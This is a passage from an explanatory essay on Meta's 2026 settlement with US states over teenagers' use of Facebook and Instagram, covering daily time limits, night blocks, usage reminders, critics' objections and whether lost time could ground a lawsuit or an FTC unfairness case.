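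Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the main agreement as a court judgment on 26 August. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates from the agreement's exhibits that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. The higher figure is only about 0.7% of Meta's advertising revenue over that period, if revenue stays at its second-quarter 2026 level. The changes to the apps may therefore matter more than the payments.

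Those changes include limits on time, some of which become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules:

| Default for users under 18 | At first | If the three rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app, and two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can loosen these defaults. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the daily limit, but compilations of short clips and videos padded with silence do, even if they are that long. When the time runs out, Meta may not suggest that the teenager switch to messaging or a long video. The agreement also requires Meta to look for second accounts, which share the same two hours.

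Meta had thus agreed in the settlement to a default time limit and a night block. The same judge had said that injured users could not sue over the absence of these measures, so plaintiffs might never have won them at trial.

The daily limit is a crude measure of waste. A 16-year-old who spends 90 minutes on Instagram every evening and regrets all of it never reaches the limit, while one who spends two and a half hours on a Saturday editing and posting videos with friends gets cut off. The night block is easier to justify, because sleep is nearly always a better use of those hours. It may also satisfy the crowd test, since a teenager misses less by leaving at midnight if other teenagers have to leave too. But messaging stays open, so some of the pressure to stay awake will remain.

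Meta must also interrupt teenagers with a "productive pause" after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. These interruptions are far more frequent than the three-hourly reminders in New York's companion-chatbot law, and closer to the break reminders that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce them, and must give an independent auditor data on how they perform. That data could provide some of the best evidence yet on whether reminders shorten sessions. But the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

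Another critic, Jennifer King, a fellow at Stanford University, notes that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, but the personalised feed remains the default. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, thinks the settlement relies too much on parents. A parent who doesn't use Instagram may find it hard to judge whether two hours is too much, though the stricter settings stay in place if parents do nothing.

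Teenagers may also move to other apps. Meta says that they "simply move to another" when one app restricts them, though it has an interest in saying so because it wants its rivals to face the same limits. Adults in the *Digital Addiction* experiment did roughly this, spending about half of the time they saved on other phone apps. This is a reason to apply limits to the whole industry. But Meta would owe the last $5 billion only if its three rivals accept the limits and the largest of them also accept comparable payments, so the states are less likely to receive it.

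Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits against Meta despite the settlement. Most of the individuals will have to show that the apps injured them, as K.G.M. did.

### Could anyone sue over lost time alone?

Nobody builds a negligence case on lost time, partly because the damages would be too small. Suppose someone spent three unwanted hours a day on an app for ten years, a total of 10,950 hours. At the 54 cents an hour estimated from the American experiment, the loss is about $5,900. Even at the federal minimum wage it is about $79,000, far below the $6 million that the Los Angeles jury awarded. A case that needs expert witnesses and years of work would cost more than it could win. The low hourly value may be wrong for a child who lost sleep or schooling, but a lawyer would then sue over the sleep or the schooling.

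A negligence claim for wasted time would probably fail, because courts generally award damages for injury to a person or their property, and wasted time is neither. Consumer law doesn't help most individuals either. In California, for example, a private person who sues under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and users of a free app usually haven't.

Government agencies have more room to act. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The agency has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If the estimate of $20.3 billion a year is roughly right, unwanted social media use might count as a substantial injury, though a court could still decide that lost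 time is not an injury.

The second condition is harder to meet. Meta could argue that anyone can avoid the loss by closing the app, and that participants in the experiment predicted their own use to within about 4%. The agency could reply that people often can't prevent a lapse they foresee, which is why participants gave up money to keep a tool that restrained them. Judges would have to decide whether a self-control problem makes a loss unavoidable. They may be reluctant to find that it does, since the same reasoning could apply to crisps and television.

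The agency could meet the third condition more easily if it challenged a single feature. Social media as a whole seems to give people far more than $20 billion of value a year, even if the usual estimates are too high. In a case about autoplay, only the benefits of autoplay would count. In the invented A/B test from the first section, every user with autoplay would have preferred to be without it, so it had no benefit to set against the lost time.

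Real features will divide opinion more evenly, and an outsider can't run the test. A company that has compared two versions already knows how much time the feature adds, and lawyers can obtain those results in court, as they did with Meta's milestones. They also need evidence of which version people wanted, which the company won't have if it never asked.
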